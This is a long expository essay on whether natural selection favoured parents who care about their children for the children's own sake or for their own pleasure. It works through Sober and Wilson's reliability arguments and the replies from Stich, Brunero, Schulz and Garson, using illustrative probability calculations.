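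Much of the book defends a controversial claim about group selection, the idea that a trait can spread because groups with many members who have it outgrow other groups. The argument about parents doesn't depend on this claim, as a review in the London Review of Books points out. It requires only ordinary selection among individuals, in which parents who look after their children better have more descendants.

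Sober and Wilson compare three possible kinds of parent. The first has an ultimate desire for the child's welfare. The second cares only about pleasure and pain, but feels good when the child is doing well and bad when the child is doing badly. The third has both kinds of motive.

Which design spreads depends on its availability, reliability and energetic efficiency. Sober and Wilson explain these criteria using the example of an organism that has no desires.

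### A bacterium that has to avoid oxygen

A bacterium poisoned by oxygen might live in a pond where the water near the surface contains more oxygen than the water further down. It could have an oxygen detector, and swim away whenever the detector registers too much oxygen. Or it could have a depth detector, and swim down whenever it is too near the surface. Both designs have the same evolutionary function, which is to keep the bacterium away from oxygen. The oxygen detector does this directly, while the depth detector does it indirectly, since it helps only insofar as depth is a guide to oxygen.

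Availability concerns which designs existed for selection to act on. If no ancestor of the bacterium ever had an oxygen detector, selection could not have made oxygen detectors common, however useful they would have been. Efficiency concerns how much energy a detector takes to build and run, since the bacterium could have used that energy to grow and divide. Selection might therefore favor a depth detector over an oxygen detector that was slightly more accurate but used much more energy.

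If both designs are available and cost about the same, reliability decides between them. Sober and Wilson's Direct/Indirect Asymmetry Principle gives conditions under which the direct design is more reliable:

- Depth is an imperfect guide to oxygen.
- The oxygen detector is at least as good at detecting oxygen as the depth detector is at detecting depth, and both do better than chance.
- Depth screens off the depth detector's reading from the oxygen level. In other words, once we know how deep the bacterium is, the reading carries no further information about oxygen.

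Some invented numbers show why these conditions favor the oxygen detector. Suppose that each detector detects its own target correctly 90% of the time, and that depth correctly indicates whether the oxygen level is dangerous 90% of the time. The oxygen detector then gives the right signal 90% of the time. The depth detector gives the right signal 82% of the time, either because its reading is correct and depth is a good guide (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or because both are wrong and the errors cancel out (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The indirect design is less reliable because it also depends on how well depth indicates oxygen.

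Without these conditions, the direct design can lose its advantage. If depth were a perfect guide to oxygen, the two detectors would do equally well. If the oxygen detector were right only 75% of the time, the bacterium would do better to rely on depth. And if oxygen itself made the depth detector register "shallow" in any oxygen-rich water, the reading would carry information about oxygen that depth alone did not. The depth detector might then be the better guide to oxygen, even if it was often wrong about depth.

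A bacterium could also have both detectors. According to the Two-is-Better-than-One Principle, two detectors are more reliable than one if each carries some information about oxygen, they work at least partly independently, and they don't interfere with each other. A second detector that failed whenever the first did would add nothing. The gain in reliability also has to be worth the resources needed to build and run a second detector.

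### The child who falls through the ice

Sober and Wilson apply these principles to three rules that could govern parental care. The rules describe what moves a parent to act, and the parent need not have them in mind.

- HED, the hedonistic rule: help the child if and only if helping will give you the most pleasure and the least pain.
- ALT, the altruistic rule: help the child if and only if helping will be good for the child.
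- PLUR, the pluralistic rule: help the child if and only if at least one of these conditions holds.

Parents can act only on what they believe, so a parent with ALT helps when they think it will benefit the child, and a parent with HED helps when they think it will make themselves feel better.

Suppose that a child falls through the ice on a frozen lake and a parent sees it happen. The parent comes to believe that the child needs help. Under ALT, this belief combines with an ultimate desire for the child's welfare, and the parent goes to the rescue. Under HED, the belief has to cause distress first, and the parent then goes to the rescue in order to end the distress:

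ALT: child in danger → belief → rescue

HED: child in danger → belief → distress → rescue

The parent's distress corresponds to the bacterium's depth. It can guide the parent to help at the right times only to the extent that it accompanies the belief that the child is in danger. Sober and Wilson think it very unlikely that the distress and the belief always occur together. If a parent is also about as good at acting on the belief as on the distress, two of the principle's conditions hold.

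The screening-off condition holds if the child's danger affects the parent's distress only through the parent's belief. Then, once we know what the parent believes, we learn nothing more about whether the child is in danger by finding out whether the parent is distressed. The condition seems to hold for the frozen lake, where the parent is upset because of what they think has happened. It is less clear that it holds for a baby's cry, which might upset a parent before they have formed any belief about what is wrong. The distress could then carry information that the belief did not, and a parent who responded to it might sometimes help sooner.

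In one respect, the principle favors the direct design more clearly for the parent than for the bacterium. The bacterium might be much better at sensing depth than oxygen, which could make up for the indirect design's extra step. The hedonistic parent has no such advantage, because both kinds of parent learn of the accident in the same way, by seeing it and forming a belief.

A hedonistic parent might also act to avoid future pain, such as years of grief, rather than to end present distress. Sober and Wilson think their argument "would remain the same" for this parent. The parent's help would depend on expecting pain instead of feeling distress, and that expectation might also be missing when the child needs help.

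The principle doesn't always count against hedonism. When people burn their fingers, they feel pain first, and the pain leads them to believe that they have been hurt:

fingers in flame → pain → belief that the fingers are injured

Here, acting to stop the pain is the direct design, and acting on a belief about injury is the indirect one, because waiting for the belief adds an unnecessary step. Pulling the hand away may be a reflex that involves no desire, but the same is true when the person then puts the burned fingers under cold water: the pain can prompt the action without a belief about injury. The principle therefore gives us a reason to think that selection made us want to avoid pain for its own sake, at least when the injury is to our own bodies.

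Together, the two examples suggest that people have several kinds of ultimate desire. On Sober and Wilson's view, a parent at the lake may well want both to save the child and to stop feeling terrible, and the Two-is-Better-than-One Principle suggests that such a parent would be more reliable than one with either desire alone. Sober and Wilson deny only that distress is all that moves parents, so evidence that it often does move them doesn't count against their view.

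### An illustrative calculation

Whether the direct design has an advantage, and how large it is, depends on how reliable each step is. Suppose a parent already believes that the child needs help. Let *p* be the probability that a direct desire for the child's welfare then produces help, *q* the probability that the belief produces distress, and *r* the probability that the distress, once it occurs, produces help. Nobody has measured these probabilities. A hedonistic parent who helps only when distressed helps with probability *q* × *r*, so the direct design is more reliable when *p* is greater than *qr*.

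A parent with both pathways fails to help only when both fail. If the pathways work independently, that parent helps with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *qr*).

| *p* | *q* | *r* | Direct desire only | Distress only | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.855 | about 0.993 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

In the first row, a direct desire and a feeling of distress are equally good at getting the parent to act (*p* = *r*). The direct design does better whenever *q* is less than 1, because the hedonistic parent also needs the belief to produce distress. In the second row, distress always gets the parent to act and a direct desire often fails to, so the indirect design does better despite its extra step.

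The main question is therefore whether a direct desire would move a parent as dependably as distress does. The Direct/Indirect Asymmetry Principle applies only if it would, and includes no reason to think so. Someone who thinks that pain is an unusually powerful motive, and that a desire without feeling behind it would often lose out to laziness or fear, will expect something like the second row. The argument for having both motives depends less on this question, since the parent with both does best in either row.

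Small differences in reliability could matter a great deal over a long childhood. Suppose a child goes through ten separate crises and will die in any of them without a parent's help. With the numbers in the first row, the child's chance of surviving all ten would be about 0.60 if the parent had only the direct desire, 0.21 if the parent had only distress, and 0.93 if the parent had both. Real children face fewer crises this deadly, and other adults may help them. But the calculation shows why Sober and Wilson emphasize reliability so much, since parents who fail to provide care may never have grandchildren.

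Both pathways begin with the belief that the child needs help, so a parent who doesn't notice the accident won't respond under any of the three rules. If the parent notices only nine accidents in ten, the probabilities in the first row fall to 0.855, about 0.77 and about 0.89. The two pathways may also fail together for other reasons, for example because the parent is too exhausted or drunk to act quickly on either motive.

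Another drawback of PLUR's either-or rule is that it can add false alarms. Suppose that when the child is fine, each pathway leads to needless help 5% of the time. If the pathways are independent, a parent with both will help needlessly 9.75% of the time. Often this won't matter much, because checking on a safe child takes only a few minutes, while a drowning child who is ignored will die. But walking onto thin ice for no reason can be fatal, and children are fine far more often than they are in danger.

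If they were a hundred times more common, adding distress to a direct desire would save about 0.043 more children per emergency but lead to 4.75 more needless rescues. The addition would be worthwhile only if the loss from a needless rescue were less than about 1% of the gain from a successful one. That is plausible for most kinds of parental care, but it doesn't follow from the Two-is-Better-than-One Principle.

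Sober and Wilson don't give a calculation of this kind. The London Review of Books asks whether they have a precise model of how different motives raise or lower reproductive success. It also asks whether a mechanism for wanting others to do well might affect behavior outside the family. A parent who also cared about the neighbors' children might give away food that the parent's own children needed. Or concern for children might come from broader mechanisms that govern how people treat friends or sexual partners, and then selection would have acted on more than its reliability in parental care. These criticisms are fair, because comparing reliability shows which design would spread only if the designs' other effects on reproductive success are roughly equal.

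### Availability and cost

Sober and Wilson argue that the other considerations are roughly equal for parents. The philosopher Neven Sesardic, in a 1999 review of the book, divides their case into two steps. They first argue that parents with at least some altruistic motivation would be more reliable than pure hedonists. They then argue that this improvement was available to our ancestors because it required no mental resources that a hedonist lacks.

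The reasoning behind the second step is that a hedonistic parent must already be able to recognize that the child is in trouble, work out what would help, and want to do it. Such a parent can already want the child to be safe, as a means to the parent's own relief. To turn this parent into an altruist, evolution would only have had to make that desire independent of the expected relief. It is harder to say whether genes could specify an ultimate desire for the child's safety, and some philosophers doubt it.

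Piccinini and Schulz argue in *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* that an ultimate desire to help others for their own sake is adaptive if the desire is reliable from one generation to the next, so that individuals don't need to learn it. A desire to care for one's children seems likely to meet this condition, since human infants have always needed a great deal of help.

Hedonism has no obvious advantage in energy use either. Sober and Wilson observe that it is simple only at the level of ultimate desires. A hedonistic parent ultimately cares only about its own pleasure and pain, with no separate ultimate desire for its child's welfare, but it still needs a desire to help the child. It also needs a mechanism that turns beliefs about the child into feelings, and beliefs about what will make those feelings better or worse. Nobody knows how much energy any of this takes, so Sober and Wilson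 can claim at most that there is no reason to think caring directly about the child takes more.

### Why distress might be a weak link

Sober and Wilson give four more specific reasons to think that a parent who relied on pleasure and pain alone would be less reliable. All four can be related to the calculation above.

One argument is that the link between belief and feeling is imperfect, so *q* is less than 1. A hedonistic parent provides care at the right times only if distress dependably follows the belief that the child is doing badly. Stich quotes their judgment that it is "quite improbable" that the correlation would be perfect. A parent might be numb from shock or grief, or might have seen the child in trouble so often that it no longer hurts. An altruistic parent in the same condition would still have a reason to act, because the desire for the child's welfare doesn't depend on a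 feeling. This is the main argument applied to a particular link. It is hard to dispute, but if the link failed only once in a thousand times, selection would favor the altruistic parent only weakly.

Another reason is that a hedonist's feelings have to be the right strength, because a hedonist compares all the pleasures and pains that they expect. The pleasure of seeing one's children do well has to be greater than the pleasure of eating chocolate ice cream, or of having one's temples massaged "to the sound of murmuring voices." At the lake, distress at the child's accident has to outweigh the fear of freezing water. If the distress is too weak, the parent will feel it but not help, which lowers *r*. The distress also has to vary with the child's situation, since a parent who found a scraped knee as upsetting as a drowning would neglect everything else. Sober and Wilson say that getting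 the amounts right may require "some tricky engineering." Stich replies to both points that natural selection has solved the same problems for fear.

The argument from redundancy applies the Two-is-Better-than-One Principle to parents. If distress and a direct desire each raise the probability of helping, and they work at least somewhat independently, then a parent with both is more likely to help than a parent with distress alone. Sober and Wilson call PLUR "a multiply connected control device" and point out that such devices have often evolved. Engineers similarly give a space shuttle backup systems because they can't eliminate errors but can make disastrous ones rarer. The argument works even if the direct desire is less dependable than distress, so it still holds given the second row of the table. But it does require the extra reliability to outweigh the disadvantages of a second pathway,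 and Stich says Sober and Wilson haven't shown that it does.

The remaining argument is that a hedonistic parent could learn not to help. Instrumental desires tend to fade when acting on them doesn't achieve their purpose. Someone who goes to a café only for good coffee will stop going if the coffee is always bad. A hedonistic parent might spend night after night comforting a baby with colic and feel no better for it. If the parent learns from experience, they should become less inclined to comfort the baby, even though the baby needs care as much as before. In the calculation, *r* would fall over time. If it fell from 0.95 to 0.50 while *q* stayed at 0.90, the parent would help in only 45% of cases. Sober and Wilson conclude that the desire to help would last only in a parent "trapped by an unalterable illusion" about the benefits of helping.

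Stich considers this their most powerful argument, but he thinks they state it carelessly. What disappointed parents learn depends on how they explain the disappointment. A parent who decides that rocking the baby was the wrong remedy can sensibly try feeding it instead, while still believing that helping the baby brings relief and still wanting to help. A hedonist therefore need not become a neglectful parent after a few failed attempts to soothe the baby.

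But the repaired argument is still a serious challenge to hedonism. As Stich describes it, a hedonistic parent has to believe that doing their best for the child will end their own distress. A parent could lose this factual belief through real evidence, misleading evidence or a mistaken theory. For example, they might become convinced that nothing they do for the child will relieve their own distress. Or they might keep the belief but discover that going for a walk brings relief sooner than comforting the baby does.

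Losing the belief that helping brings relief would impair a hedonistic parent's care much more than occasionally failing to feel distress. As Stich points out, a parent whose distress was highly but imperfectly correlated with the child's needs could still do quite a good job. Without the belief, however, the parent would no longer have any motive to help and would do so only by accident.

An altruistic parent doesn't face this danger. They can be wrong about which remedy will work, and they may give up on one that has failed, but their desire for the child to get better is ultimate, so it doesn't depend on what they believe about how they themselves will feel. Stich accepts that this would be an advantage over a hedonist who relied on ordinary beliefs, but he doubts that a hedonist has to link helping with relief through a belief that experience can overturn.

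## The case that a pleasure-seeking parent could be just as reliable

Stich's doubt about that belief is part of a wider criticism of Sober and Wilson. They described the hedonistic parent only in outline, so he worked out the possible designs in more detail and checked the four reliability arguments against them. He concludes only that these arguments leave open the possibility that parents are hedonists.

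### Two designs for a hedonistic parent

Stich starts with an altruistic parent and changes as little as possible to get a pleasure-seeking one. At the frozen lake, the altruistic parent believes, among other things, that the child needs help and that there is a ladder on the bank, and concludes that sliding the ladder across the ice is the best way to help. This conclusion and an ultimate desire to do whatever will most help the child together produce a desire to slide the ladder out, and the parent does so.

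A hedonistic parent can go through all the same steps, including wanting to do whatever will most help the child. The only difference is that this desire is instrumental. Stich describes two ways it might arise.

In Future Pain Hedonism, the parent believes that they will feel bad later if they don't help now:

desire for pleasure and no pain + belief that not helping will feel bad → desire to help → rescue

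This parent doesn't have to feel anything at the lake. They only have to expect guilt or grief.

Current Pain Hedonism is more complicated:

1. The parent believes that the child needs help.
2. This belief makes the parent feel bad.
3. The parent recognizes that they feel bad, and that the child's need is the reason.
4. The parent already believes that when a child's need makes them feel bad, doing what is most helpful will stop the feeling. They conclude that helping now will bring relief.
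5. This conclusion combines with the ultimate desire for pleasure and no pain to produce a desire to help.
6. The parent works out how to help, just as the altruist does.

The third step is necessary because parents can't reason from their distress unless they believe that they are distressed and have a belief about why. A parent who thought the cold was causing their distress, for example, might go indoors instead of helping their child.

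Stich points out that two of Sober and Wilson's arguments don't apply to Future Pain Hedonism, although they thought their case was equally good against both designs. Those arguments concern the step from belief to feeling, which Future Pain Hedonism doesn't have. He is right that a failure to feel distress at the lake would not stop this parent from going onto the ice. But a version of the argument about strength still applies, because the parent has to expect enough pain to act. A parent who expected to feel only slightly guilty would stay off the ice.

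### What fear shows about distress

A parent whose care depends on present distress will sometimes fail to feel it. Stich replies that natural selection has produced the same weakness elsewhere. Beliefs often trigger anger, fear and disgust, which then govern what people do. In principle, we could have evolved to act without these feelings. Instead of fear, we might have had an ultimate desire to protect ourselves whenever we believed we were in danger. That design would never have failed for lack of fear, but we evolved fear anyway. We would therefore need some further reason to think that parental care evolved to work without feelings, and Sober and Wilson don't provide one.

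This is a good answer to the claim that selection avoids unreliable feelings, but it helps hedonism less than it might seem to. Hedonism requires more than a feeling somewhere between the belief and the act. It requires people to act in order to change how they feel. Someone who runs from a tiger is running because they are afraid, but what they want may be to get away from the tiger, not to get rid of the fear. Parental distress could work in the same way:

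child in danger → belief → distress → ultimate desire for the child's safety → rescue

This parent is an altruist but depends on distress just as much as the Current Pain hedonist does. The example of fear therefore supports designs that use feelings, hedonistic or not. Likewise, the weak link between belief and feeling is an objection to some altruistic designs as well as some hedonistic ones.

### Strong enough to win, and worth the cost of a backup

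Sober and Wilson also thought it would take "tricky engineering" to give a hedonist's feelings the right strength. Stich again uses fear as an example. A tiger on the path has to frighten you much more than the thought of stubbing your toe as you run away, and selection did produce that difference.

He also reports a reply from the philosopher Edouard Machery that seems decisive. Altruistic parents have other ultimate desires too, perhaps for food, warmth and their own survival. At the lake, their desire for the child's welfare has to be stronger than their desire to stay out of freezing water. On an ordinary evening, it has to be weak enough to let them eat and sleep. So selection has to get the strengths of desires right whether parents are altruists or pleasure-seekers. This problem is hard to see in Sober and Wilson's rule for the altruist, which is to do whatever is good for the child,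 as though the parent wanted nothing else. With the other desires included, the argument about strength gives altruism no clear advantage.

The argument from redundancy compared a second motive to a space shuttle's backup systems. Stich replies that engineers often build crucial systems without backups, as the loss of the shuttle Columbia illustrates. Natural selection often does the same, which is why people have no backup for a damaged heart or liver. Backups also have drawbacks, and Stich thinks the argument gives no support to the pluralistic parent until someone shows that the extra reliability outweighs them.

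How well the comparison with hearts holds depends on the drawbacks of a second motive. A second heart would need space and energy for a lifetime, but a second motive might need very little of either. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, defends Sober and Wilson's view that altruism needs no more energy than hedonism by noting that representing "you eat ice cream" shouldn't take more effort than representing "I eat ice cream." That leaves open how large the drawbacks of having both motives would be, since a second pathway can also cause needless rescues. But if the benefit of redundancy is real and the drawbacks may be small, Stich's verdict that it gives pluralism no support seems too harsh. It gives some support, which a good estimate of the drawbacks could strengthen or remove.

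### A link that evidence can't break

Stich takes the remaining argument, about the fragile belief that helping brings relief, much more seriously. His answer depends on what a belief is.

On the usual view, beliefs are "inferentially integrated," meaning that people can gain or lose a belief by reasoning from almost any of their other beliefs. A parent can therefore lose the belief that comforting the baby will bring relief.

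But philosophers and psychologists also describe states that resemble beliefs and are much harder to change. These states represent the world as being a certain way and guide behavior, but they respond to few of the person's other beliefs, and people usually can't detect them by introspection. Stich named them sub-doxastic states in 1978. The most familiar example is the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that people speak and understand their language using rules they can't state. A student who learns a completely mistaken theory of English grammar will go on speaking English exactly as before.

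As another example, the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke propose that children are born with "core beliefs" about physical objects and number. Many people later learn theories that contradict some of these beliefs, but the core beliefs don't change and still affect how people perform in experiments.

Suppose that the link between helping and relief is a state of this kind:

desire for pleasure and no pain + sub-doxastic link from helping to relief → desire to help → rescue

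After several weeks, the parent of the baby with colic may believe, with good reason, that comforting the baby does nothing for their own distress. But the sub-doxastic state doesn't respond to this belief. It still combines with the desire for pleasure to produce a desire to help, so the parent gets up again the next night. The parent's beliefs about *how* to help are ordinary ones and remain open to evidence. Selection would have to shield only one assumption from evidence, that helping the baby will make the parent feel better.

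Sober and Wilson objected that hedonism would require an "unalterable illusion", but Stich accepts something close to it. A representation can help an organism survive and reproduce even if it isn't strictly true. In several areas, selection seems to have produced sub-doxastic states that keep useful representations in place, and it often produces the same solution again. If it did so here, the hedonist's desire to help would be as secure as the altruist's.

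Making the link sub-doxastic solves only the problem of the fragile belief. A Current Pain hedonist with such a link would still do nothing if the distress failed to occur. The most reliable hedonist is therefore a Future Pain hedonist with a sub-doxastic link.

| Design | Must the parent feel distress first? | Could evidence remove the motive to help? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct desire for the child's welfare | no | no |
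| Current Pain, ordinary belief | yes | yes |
| Future Pain, ordinary belief | no | yes |
| Current Pain, sub-doxastic link | yes | hardly |
| Future Pain, sub-doxastic link | no | hardly |

The possibility of a reliable hedonist doesn't refute Sober and Wilson. They claimed that hedonism was *unlikely* to have evolved, and showing that a reliable hedonist could exist doesn't show how likely selection was to produce one. Stich offers no evidence that parents have a sub-doxastic link of this kind. His examples concern grammar and objects, while this link would have to predict the parent's own feelings and feed into their desires. Still, Sober and Wilson compared altruists only with hedonists who rely on ordinary beliefs. If a more reliable form of hedonism was available to our ancestors, that comparison doesn't show which design evolved.

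### Is it still a desire for a means?

The reply also depends on whether the desire to help is still instrumental when the link is sub-doxastic. If the desire is ultimate, this parent is an altruist, and Stich has described a new way hedonism could be false.

Stich thinks it is natural to call the desire instrumental, since the person has it only because they think satisfying it will lead to something else they want. But the parent of the baby with colic may not think this, since they would sincerely deny it. On Sober and Wilson's definition, someone wants a thing solely as a means only if they want it because of what they *believe* it will bring. Stich distinguishes sub-doxastic states from beliefs, so on a strict reading the parent's desire is not instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a looser definition, on which instrumental desires are those "produced or sustained"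 by practical reasoning. This would include the parent's desire if practical reasoning can use sub-doxastic states. Garson leaves open how belief-like a state has to be, and notes that different answers lead to slightly different versions of hedonism.

Stich's later paper, *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* (2016), makes the problem harder for him. In it, he imagines Tom, a teenager who wants to go for a long run every day so that he can make the US Olympic team. Tom eventually realizes that he will never be fast enough. He still wants to run every day, though he doesn't think it is a good way to get anything else he wants. Stich concludes that Tom's desire, which began as instrumental, has become ultimate. He rejects the objection that a desire's origin fixes its type forever. In his view, both sides would agree that a desire for someone's welfare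 is ultimate if the person who has it doesn't *now* believe that satisfying it will satisfy another desire. By that test, the desire of the parent who expects no relief seems ultimate too.

But unlike Tom, who would still want to run if he lost all interest in the Olympics, this parent wants to help only because of a continuing desire for pleasure. If a drug made the hedonistic parent indifferent to their own feelings, the sub-doxastic link would have no desire to combine with, and the parent would stop wanting to help the child. An altruistic parent who took the same drug would still go out on the ice. Since hedonists claim that concern for others depends on concern for one's own feelings in this way, it is reasonable to call the hedonistic parent's desire instrumental. Sober and Wilson's definition would then have to cover belief-like states as well as beliefs.

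A good feeling connected to a desire does not always show that the person ultimately wants pleasure. *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations* (Brunero 2002) contrasts two people who want their fathers to be healthy. Alice wants it because her father's health will make her mother happy. Barry gets a warm feeling from wanting it. The desire itself produces that feeling, rather than his father's health, and Barry may not have noticed the effect. The feeling is therefore no evidence of what he ultimately wants.

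Brunero uses this distinction against a comparison that Sober and Wilson make. They imagine a heroin addict who can get heroin only by helping people, and argue that someone who helps in order to feel good is no more an altruist than the addict. Brunero replies that the addict helps because he believes it will get him heroin, whereas most people who feel good about helping aren't guided by a belief that it will make them feel good.

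Stich's parent falls between the addict and Barry. Like the addict, the parent is guided by an internal state that represents helping as a way to feel better, but unlike the addict, they can't report that state or reason their way out of it. If there were no such representation, and the desire to help had lasted only because it was associated with pleasure, hedonism would become a theory of how people acquire and keep their desires.

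### A hedonistic twin for every altruist

Stich's design suggests a general recipe. For any ultimate desire, adding a sub-doxastic link from its object to pleasure produces a hedonist who wants the same thing just as steadily. Before Stich published his criticism, Harman (2000), in *Can evolutionary theory provide evidence against psychological hedonism?*, had argued that Sober and Wilson need such a recipe, but that having one would undermine their case.

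Sober and Wilson argue that neither psychological experiments nor philosophical arguments give us grounds to reject hedonism, but also that natural selection is unlikely to have made pleasure and pain our only source of motivation. They defend the first claim case by case. When an experiment seems to reveal an unselfish motive, they suggest a selfish one that would explain the same result, such as a wish to avoid feeling guilty later.

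Harman objects that a few hedonistic explanations don't show that one will always be available. To show that, Sober and Wilson would need a general procedure for turning any account of motivation into a hedonistic one. But they could then apply the procedure to the altruistic parent in their own evolutionary argument. This would give them a hedonistic parent who fits the same evidence, so they would have no reason to think that selection favored the altruist.

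Brunero reaches a similar conclusion with a mechanism he calls EGO-ALT. Parents with this mechanism follow the same instruction as in Sober and Wilson's altruistic rule, to do whatever is best for their children, but they have the instruction only because following it brings rewards such as warm feelings or freedom from guilt. Brunero argues that EGO-ALT was as likely to evolve as altruism because selection acts on behavior, and both mechanisms produce the same behavior. If EGO-ALT were less reliable in practice, as Sober and Wilson might reply, psychologists could presumably observe the difference, and experiments could settle the question after all.

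Sober and Wilson can avoid the dilemma by weakening their first claim. They could say only that experiments haven't yet ruled out hedonism, a claim that doesn't require a general procedure. They could add that a difference may be large enough to matter in evolution but much too small to detect in a laboratory. Suppose that altruistic parents help in 95% of emergencies and hedonistic parents in 94.9%. An experiment would need roughly 750,000 parents of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if researchers already knew which parents were which.

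Sober and Wilson could also deny that identical behavior makes two designs equally likely to evolve. One of them might use more energy, take up more attention or require a rarer mutation, a possibility Brunero overlooks. But Sober and Wilson rested their case on reliability and argued that the other considerations were about equal, so they would need a new argument that the hedonistic design is worse in one of these ways.

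### Does the hedonist pay for the extra step?

Garson thinks Stich has narrowed the gap in reliability without closing it. In Stich's design, the parent needs an ultimate desire for their own welfare, a sub-doxastic link and an instrumental desire to help, whereas in Sober and Wilson's the parent needs only an ultimate desire for the child's welfare. The hedonistic design can therefore fail in more ways. For example, a mutation might prevent the sub-doxastic link from developing. Garson admits that the difference may be small, but points out that small differences in fitness can have major effects over enough time.

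This count is a little unfair to the hedonist. Altruistic parents presumably want pleasure for themselves too, so that desire isn't an extra part. And if a mutation could prevent the link from developing, another could prevent the altruist's desire from developing. Each kind of parent has to inherit one trait specifically concerned with children. The hedonist's motive still has to pass through an additional step, which can go wrong. But if this happened only once in a thousand emergencies, the altruist's advantage would be very small, and a slight disadvantage of another kind could cancel it.

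The philosopher Armin Schulz has a better argument, which doesn't depend on any difference in reliability. In *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?* (2013), Schulz accepts that an egoist with a suitably "sticky" belief could behave exactly like an altruist, but argues that this design would be a temporary stage on the way to either altruism or reflex. Organisms benefit from using beliefs and desires instead of reflexes when this simplifies a complicated decision. A sticky belief doesn't seem to simplify anything, because the parent works out the same desire to help every time. That effort could be saved by making the desire ultimate, or by removing it too and letting the child's need trigger help as a reflex.

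Schulz (2016) develops the point about effort in *Altruism, egoism, or neither*, arguing that organisms with non-egoistic motives can often work out how to help more quickly and with less concentration and attention. At the lake, an altruist can go straight to working out how to get the child out, while a hedonist also has to connect the child's rescue with their own feelings.

A defender of Stich's design could answer that the parent doesn't have to repeat this reasoning in every emergency, because the desire to help might form once and then stay. But if the desire would survive without its link to pleasure, it has become ultimate, like Tom's desire to run. If it wouldn't, some mechanism must keep track of the link, which would take some resources, though perhaps not many. Stich suggests in his later paper that people probably don't keep careful track of the beliefs behind their instrumental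 desires, so he expects many of these desires to become ultimate.

Schulz argues that pressure away from pure egoism can produce altruists, but also animals that help by reflex or to get help in return. Neither alternative seems enough to explain human parental care. A newborn can't return a favor for years, and no reflex could cover everything a parent has to do, from treating a fever to finding a ladder to rescue a child from a frozen lake. If the extra step in a hedonist's reasoning did push human ancestors away from hedonism, the most likely result is an ultimate desire for the child's welfare. But the push would have been weak if that step took only a moment's thought.

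## Pleasure as the teacher of desires

Hedonists say the parent at the lake wants pleasure or relief, while altruists say the parent just wants the child to be safe. But pleasure might have strengthened the parent's desire for the child's safety years earlier without being what the parent wants now. Hedonists would then be right that human motives depend on pleasure, but wrong about what people want.

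### Two ways pleasure could govern us

Garson thinks Bentham's remark about our "two sovereign masters" is ambiguous. Pleasure could govern us by being what we desire, or by strengthening some desires and letting others die out.

Inferential hedonism, the theory that Sober and Wilson attacked, holds that people want anything besides pleasure only because they believe it will bring them pleasure. Reinforcement hedonism puts no limit on what people ultimately want, but holds that an ultimate desire lasts only if it has some regular connection with pleasure, whatever the person believes about that connection. On this view, a parent can want a child to be safe for the child's own sake, but would soon stop wanting this if the connection with pleasure were broken.

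Suppose that a new father feels responsible for his baby daughter but not especially attached to her. He holds her every evening until she falls asleep, and he finds her warmth and weight very pleasant. After a few months he cares about her a great deal. When she is four, she falls through the ice and he goes in after her. If the pleasant evenings made the difference, the causes fall into two chains, years apart:

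pleasant contact → stronger desire for the child to be safe

belief that the child is in danger + desire for the child to be safe → rescue

Pleasure explains why he has such a strong desire, but it plays no part in his reasoning at the lake. His desire is ultimate because it doesn't depend on a belief that her safety will bring him something else he wants. As with Stich's runner, Tom, how the desire arose doesn't determine what kind of desire it is now.

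If a drug had removed all his pleasure and pain that morning, he would still have gone out on the ice. Reinforcement hedonism implies only that his concern would later fade without pleasure to sustain it.

Some desires last a lifetime without being satisfied, such as a monk's desire for sex or anyone's desire for world peace. Garson attributes this to the pleasure people can get from imagining that they have what they want. The same explanation covers a person who enjoys daydreaming about revenge but knows that taking it would be unpleasant. Inferential hedonism has trouble with this case because the person seems to want something without expecting to enjoy it.

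The father's pleasure came from holding the baby, so we might expect it to strengthen a desire to hold her rather than a desire for her to be safe. A father who had learned only to want to hold her would be little help to her at the lake. Parents presumably also enjoy seeing a baby feed, smile and grow, which has more to do with her welfare. But a reinforcement hedonist still has to explain why the father comes to want his daughter to be well, and not just to see her smiling.

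### The rat and the sugar water

Garson finds support for reinforcement hedonism in the "hedonic interface theory" of the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. Dickinson thinks two systems control an animal's behavior. One consists of reflexes, habits and learned associations, and it usually reflects what the body needs. The other represents goals and plans how to achieve them, but these goals can easily be bad for the animal. The function of pleasure and pain is to keep the goals in line with the body's needs. When an animal achieves a goal, the feeling that follows raises or lowers the value the animal places on that goal.

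In one experiment, Dickinson let a rat drink sugar water and made it nauseous several hours later. The rat now associated sugar water with nausea, but it didn't know that drinking more would make it feel sick, and it kept trying to get some. When it next tasted sugar water, it felt sick at once and quickly lost interest. Dickinson interprets this to mean that the rat's goal had been sugar water all along, and that the nausea changed how much the rat valued it.

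An ordinary hedonist can explain the same behavior. The rat wanted pleasure, expected sugar water to provide it, and then learned it didn't. Garson accepts this, and says the experiment supports reinforcement hedonism only if we have other grounds for rejecting the inferential kind. He thinks Sober and Wilson's argument provides those grounds. The experiment is therefore no stronger as evidence than their argument, which Stich's hedonist designs weaken.

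Garson also considers whether Sober and Wilson's argument would count against reinforcement hedonism, whose rival would be a design that can maintain a desire without pleasure. Sober and Wilson could treat altruism and ordinary hedonism as needing about the same amount of energy because the two differ only in what people want. But reinforcement hedonism and its rival differ in the machinery that maintains desires, and nobody knows how much energy either kind of machinery uses.

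That is a fair reply about efficiency, but reliability is still a problem. If only pleasure sustains the desire to help, the parent of the baby with colic should gradually lose that desire, as Sober and Wilson's hedonist would. Garson could answer that the parent enjoys imagining the baby well again. That pleasure might sustain the desire for a few bad weeks, but a desire that could survive without any pleasure would be more reliable, and so would have had some selective advantage.

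Garson thinks the strongest objection is that pleasure may be only one of several things that maintain desires. He admits that he has no argument against this, and treats it as a question for experiments. He adds that traditional hedonists should welcome his theory because it keeps what attracted them to hedonism without the main difficulties. That gives hedonists a reason to like the theory, but it isn't evidence that pleasure alone maintains desires.

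### Pleasure as a common currency

Pleasure may also play a part in the decision itself, which gives hedonists a new argument. Carruthers (2023) develops this argument in detail in *Human Motives* in order to refute it. His summary of the book, *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"* (2024), describes its target as a powerful new form of hedonism based on the science of feeling.

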